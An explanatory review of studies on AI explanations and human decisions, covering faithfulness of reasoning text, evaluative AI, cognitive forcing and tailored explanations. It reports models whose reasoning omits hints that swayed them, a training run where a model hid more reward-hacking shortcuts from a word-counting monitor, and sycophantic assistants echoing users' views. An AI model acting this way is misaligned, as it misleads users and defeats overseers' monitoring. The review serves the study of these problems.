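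Part of that difference may come from the labels. The model wrote the short and long explanations in separate runs, and it gave 8 of the 60 items a different label the second time. In one case, the short explanation presented an item as right-leaning and the long one as centrist, each with sensible reasons. A participant saw only one of them and could not know that the model had also produced an explanation for a different label.

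### Which sentence mattered?

Reasoning text looks checkable because it sets out its steps in order. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier step influenced a later one. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote the reasoning text while solving primary school maths problems. Both models solved all the problems correctly, so participants didn't have to spot wrong answers.

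To find out which sentences mattered, Levy and colleagues removed one sentence from the text and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something quite different, the removed sentence had influenced the original. The models always chose the most likely next word, so chance couldn't cause the change. Participants then saw a sentence with four earlier ones and had to pick the one that had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing.

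One problem involved James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model had written, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice for the earlier sentence this depended on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead began a sentence about what it should find first. Many readers would probably choose an earlier sentence that repeated the length of the sprints, but removing it made no real difference, presumably because the model could still get the length from the question.

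The 80 participants answered 50 such questions each and were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right on only 40% of those questions. People did no better if they took longer, had a scientific background or were already familiar with reasoning text.

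The average combines two very different results. Participants were right about DeepSeek-R1's text 37.8% of the time but about Qwen-3's only 20.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They may have applied the same ideas about how an argument works to both models, ideas that fit DeepSeek-R1 somewhat and Qwen-3 not at all.

Levy and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't assume reasoning text accurately describes how a model works. Their results support this, but they don't show that people are bad at following arguments. Someone who picks the length of the sprints has understood the arithmetic but misjudged what made the model write its next sentence. That mistake matters to a developer looking for a fault, but not to a parent checking homework.

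The test can also miss an influence when two sentences contain the same information. Removing either one may change nothing, so neither counts as an influence even if the model needed one of them. Levy and colleagues asked participants about their education and their use of AI, but not about how they thought such models work, so the experiment can't show whether a better mental model of the system would have helped.

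### How faithful is reasoning text?

Even someone who understood every step of an explanation would be misled if it left out what had decided the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a suggested answer in the question could change a language model's answer without appearing in its reasoning text. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning texts short or added mistakes to them, and found that the effect on the final answer varied a lot from task to task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two models hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

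Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In more than 10,000 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because the hint had influenced it. Young then had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the reasoning text acknowledged relying on the hint.

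The text did so 69.7% of the time overall, ranging from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. Larger models weren't clearly more faithful than smaller ones. The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and on how the text was judged. Young's second method searched the text for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Where the hint seemed to come from | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
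|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading program | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for experts, probably because a reasoning text can mention the expert and then present the answer as the result of a separate calculation. The phrase search would count the mention, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the expert.

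Reading a trend into these percentages is therefore risky. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the model may have changed. Young also describes work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and less than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score for a model would hide such differences.

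The low rates for opinions are especially relevant to confirmation bias. Sharma and colleagues, whose work Young cites, found that five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. Suppose a loan officer asks a chatbot whether an applicant's low income explains a refusal. The chatbot may agree because the officer suggested it, but give other reasons for its answer. The officer would then mistake the answer for independent confirmation of their own belief. This is an extrapolation, since Young's hints came from an imaginary expert and not from the user, but the situations are similar.

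Final answers mention the hint much less often than the reasoning text does. A rough keyword count found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Users who read only the answer, as many do, would almost never learn that the hint had played a part.

Young planted the hints in these experiments and knew what to look for, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice doesn't know what might have influenced its answer. The reasoning text can omit the real influence without containing a false statement or a weak argument, so reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the omission.

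### When training makes reasoning look better

Rewarding reasoning models for good answers during training can also affect how convincing their reasoning text is. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took reasoning text from one model, removed any statement of the final answer, and gave it to other models to continue. On a set of medical calculations, models gave the same answer 25% of the time without any reasoning text and as much as 66% of the time with shared text. They often agreed on a wrong answer.

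Pal and colleagues then trained two small models on these calculations. After training, other models that read the first model's reasoning agreed with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but they were right no more often than before. The second model's reasoning increased both agreement and accuracy, so training doesn't always raise agreement alone.

People seem to like reasoning text that consistently leads models to one answer. Fifteen researchers in computer science and healthcare rated texts produced by four methods for how clear and easy to follow they were. Their ratings matched how consistently a text led models to one answer more closely than how often that answer was right. Four methods are too few to establish a pattern. Many of the raters also lacked the medical knowledge to check the calculations, as most people do when they ask an AI about an unfamiliar subject.

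Training can also put direct pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a small training run that did this. The quoted passage is about reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

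During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning text, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took but didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in how often words about shortcuts appeared, so it doesn't show a simple switch from open shortcuts to hidden ones. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the increase in signs of them, the number of hidden ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer words. Anyone who monitored it by counting those words would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had got worse.

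Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning text, so the pressure on the text probably caused the drop. The evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any released model, and nobody tested whether people found the resulting texts more convincing.

The same thing could happen to explanations meant for users, even if nobody intends to deceive them. Suppose a lender trains a language model to write refusal letters that lead to fewer complaints. Applicants complain more often when a letter mentions their browser, so the model learns to write about income instead. The scoring software still uses applicants' browsers in its scores, but the lender no longer receives the complaints that might have alerted it to this.

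## Can explanations be designed so that users question what they believe?

A lender that optimizes its letters to prevent complaints will end up with explanations that nobody questions. Researchers have tried to design systems that encourage users to question instead. Some withhold the AI's answer, at least temporarily, and others focus the explanation on what the user has probably got wrong.

### Evidence without a recommendation

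Tim Miller's survey brought much of the psychology of explanation into explainable AI, but he later decided that explaining recommendations was the wrong approach for many decisions. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

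Most AI systems that give explanations resemble Miller's Bluster, an adviser who recommends an option and justifies it. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, may rule out unlikely options but doesn't have to recommend one. The user picks an option, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then try another. Miller intends this for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to think about. It would suit a loan officer with a difficult application better than a lender processing thousands a day.

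Suppose the officer is inclined to refuse an applicant with a low income. A system like Bluster might recommend refusal and cite the income. An evaluative system would show that the income counts towards refusal but the applicant's steady job counts against it. The officer could then ask for the evidence on approving the loan.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind with a measure called weight of evidence. For the possibility that a borrower will default, it is:

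weight of evidence = log(share of defaulters with the feature ÷ share of repayers with the feature)

A positive weight makes default more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With invented figures, the officer might see this:

| Feature | Defaulters who have it | Repayers who have it | Weight of evidence for default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 40% | 20% | +0.69 |
| Steady job | 30% | 60% | −0.69 |
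| Browser | 15% | 10% | +0.41 |

If 10% of all borrowers default, this applicant's risk would be 18% based on low income alone. Based on all three features, it would be 14%, assuming the features are independent among defaulters and among repayers.

Le and colleagues also suggest that users adjust the weights of features they consider more or less important. For instance, a doctor should ignore dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion. But an officer who doubled the weight of income and ignored the browser would be back at 18%, so adjusting the weights can reintroduce users' prior beliefs.

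The evidence in the table is about borrowers, so it mainly informs the officer's domain model, not their system model.

### Does the evidence help?

Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong on half of the houses.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
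| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with the answer hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% |

People who saw evidence about every price were 22 points more likely to choose the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. For people who saw a recommendation, the gap was 8 points. Those who saw the evidence took no longer to decide. However, the evidence came from the same model as the hidden answer, so it could be just as wrong. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose that price.

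*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports less encouraging results. In this experiment, 375 people estimated how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. One group could click to see the evidence on each side. Their average squared error was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. Always answering "50%" would have scored 0.250. The differences were not statistically significant, but there was no sign that offering the evidence helped.

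The evaluative group also took about ten seconds longer per stranger than people with no help. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence every time. Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. When asked how they had decided, people in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6 of the strangers' characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 for people with no help. Some people in the evaluative group may have let the AI's evidence replace their own thinking.

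Accuracy may not be the only thing that recommendations affect. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They measured how much evidence people needed before saying yes:

threshold = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate))

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A loan officer who catches 84% of future defaulters and wrongly refuses 16% of repayers has a threshold of 0. An officer who catches 50% and wrongly refuses 2% is about as good at telling defaulters from repayers but has a threshold of about 1.

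Participants were about equally accurate in all groups. Recommendations alone lowered their threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task did not protect people from the shift.

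Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. But the baseline in their analysis was 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations may have moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For an officer deciding whom to refuse, a lower threshold means turning away more people who would have repaid.

The same idea can also work after the AI has answered. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the answers people accepted were least often wrong when the explanations were two-sided.

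### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but interrupts users before they can simply accept it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how professionals in those fields use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid hasty mistakes.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestion. Participants had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Their task was to make a meal healthier by finding and replacing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The analysis covered 199 people, and the AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

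When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its suggestion and explanation right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for cognitive forcing. Forcing also raised the share of these cases in which people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% for people working without the AI. Across all the meals, forcing made people no more accurate than ordinary explanations did.

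Participants found the system more complex with forcing. When suggestions were wrong, the benefit of forcing was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thinking, so the people who most need it may benefit least. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to be more willing to tolerate the extra effort, but says consumers typically abandon systems that demand it.

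Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The review *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. Giving people more time may help. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues mention a study in which participants disagreed with wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds instead of 10.

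### Can answering first entrench a belief?

An officer who has written down "refuse, low income" has an answer to defend. If the software then recommends approval, the officer may look for reasons to reject its advice. They might have considered the recommendation more openly if they hadn't written down an answer first.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with each X-ray, and eight had to record their own diagnosis before seeing them. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Their final judgements were slightly less accurate than the AI alone (90% compared with 94%).

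But the radiologists had good reason to be sceptical. Only about half of the problems the AI flagged were real, according to the majority opinion of other radiologists. Recording a diagnosis first may also have protected them from some of the AI's mistakes. On the findings that were easiest to check, those who did this were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its findings immediately. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse.

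Recording an answer first evidently doesn't always make people stick to it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and they accepted the AI's in 79% of the 499 cases where the two differed. The diagnoses they accepted were right 96% of the time. Professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of such cases, less often than junior doctors did.

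People seem less likely to change that answer when they are more confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for who was right. Spillner and colleagues found that participants were also less likely to switch if they had spent longer on their first choice. Neither result proves that committing to an answer causes the resistance, because people may have good reasons to be confident or take their time. A better test would have everyone think about the case for the same length of time but ask only half of them to record an answer.

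### Explaining where the AI differs from the user

A system can show its answer immediately and still challenge users if it can predict what they expect. In their 2021 paper on belief projection, Yang and colleagues proposed doing this with a method called Bayesian teaching. A program models the user's beliefs, estimates how each possible explanation would change them, and favours the explanations that would bring them closest to the truth about the AI.

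Suppose the lender's software goes by applicants' browsers, but the loan officer thinks there is an 80% chance that it goes by income and a 20% chance that it goes by browser. The program can show either of two real records:

- In record A, the software refused someone with a low income. The officer would expect to see this 90% of the time if the software went by income and 50% of the time if it went by browser.
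- In record B, two applicants differed only in their browser, and the software refused one of them. The officer would expect this 10% of the time if the software went by income and 90% of the time if it went by browser.

Bayes' rule gives the officer's new belief in "browser":

after record A: (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12

after record B: (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

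Bayesian teaching would favour record B, while a program designed to match the officer's beliefs would choose A. An officer who started out 95% sure of "income" would be only 32% sure of "browser" after record B, but a second, independent pair like it would raise that to 81%. The program could therefore calculate how much evidence a stubborn user needs.

Yang and colleagues found that examples chosen this way made people less likely to assume that an image classifier would answer as they would, and better at predicting its answers. Unlike model reconciliation, the method doesn't need lists of facts, but it needs a good estimate of what the user believes.

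A rough estimate of what users believe may be enough. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted what an average person would answer and explained why the AI's answer was different. Their 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system said that many people would choose resistance training for her, then explained that pilates would do more for her flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it was gentle and that she could do it indoors.

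Participants also did five exercises without the AI before and after using it. Their own skill improved more with the contrasting explanations than with the ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Contrasting the AI's answer with a random alternative seemed to teach them less than contrasting it with the predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant.

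The system predicted people's answers instead of asking for them. Another group had to answer first and then saw the AI's answer contrasted with their own. That group learned about as much as those whose answers were predicted, but felt less competent and less in control. Predicting the user's answer may therefore avoid some of the annoyance of cognitive forcing.

One reason for caution is that Buçinca and colleagues made the AI err by recommending the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose. In those cases, the explanation supported a common misconception over a less common one. The experiment also lasted only one session and measured what people learned about exercise rather than about the AI.

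### Changing what people think of their own ability

Training people to resist their biases is a more direct approach. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* mentions that training people through observation reduced cognitive biases and made them more willing to take advice. Being more willing would help a loan officer who rejects good advice, but it could harm one who already trusts the software too much.

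Explanations may reduce overconfidence without special training. In two experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability. They also delegated more often and more effectively.

Suppose a loan officer is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, while the software is right about 80% of both. If the two groups are equally large, the officer alone is right 70% of the time. An officer who believes they are right about 90% of all applicants will never delegate to the software. But if they know they are worse at judging self-employed applicants, they will hand those over, and together they and the software will be right 85% of the time, better than either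 alone.

The effect occurred mainly when the explanation showed experts that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. This seems to conflict with the study by Bauer and colleagues, in which confident property experts were slow to adopt explanations that contradicted them. But someone can keep a belief about balconies and still become less sure that they are good at pricing apartments. Perhaps disagreeing with an AI makes experts doubt themselves more readily than it changes their beliefs about the subject. This doubt is useful only if the AI is better than the experts at the cases they hand over.

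### Using a person's beliefs to flatter them

Bayesian teaching can steer a user towards any belief, true or false. A lender that wanted the loan officer to keep believing in income could run the same program with "income" as the target, and it would select record A. Both records are genuine, so a rule against false statements would not prevent this. The more accurately the program modelled the officer's beliefs, the better it would be at correcting or confirming them.

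*Advice from artificial intelligence* warns that an adviser designed to suit people's preferences could become an echo chamber. *Who Does What?* describes systems in which a language model acts as a "user aligner", giving answers compatible with what the user already thinks. Such answers are easier to take in, which is also the usual argument for fitting explanations to users' beliefs.

An AI can echo its users even if nobody designs it to. In a 2025 randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, some clinicians got the AI's opinion first, while others gave their own diagnoses before the AI responded. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group, matched by patient. The AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it went second.

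The researchers counted diagnoses, not explanations, and some of the repeated diagnoses may have been right. But 96% of the clinicians who got the AI's opinion first and 97% of those who got it second said its recommendations had made them more confident. In the second group, the AI probably agreed with clinicians partly because it was repeating what they had just told it.

As a precaution, the AI could record its own diagnosis before it sees the clinician's, so that the clinician's opinion doesn't influence it. A personalised explanation would still have to take that opinion into account. The system could use it to find the evidence most likely to change the clinician's mind, or the evidence the clinician would most like to hear.
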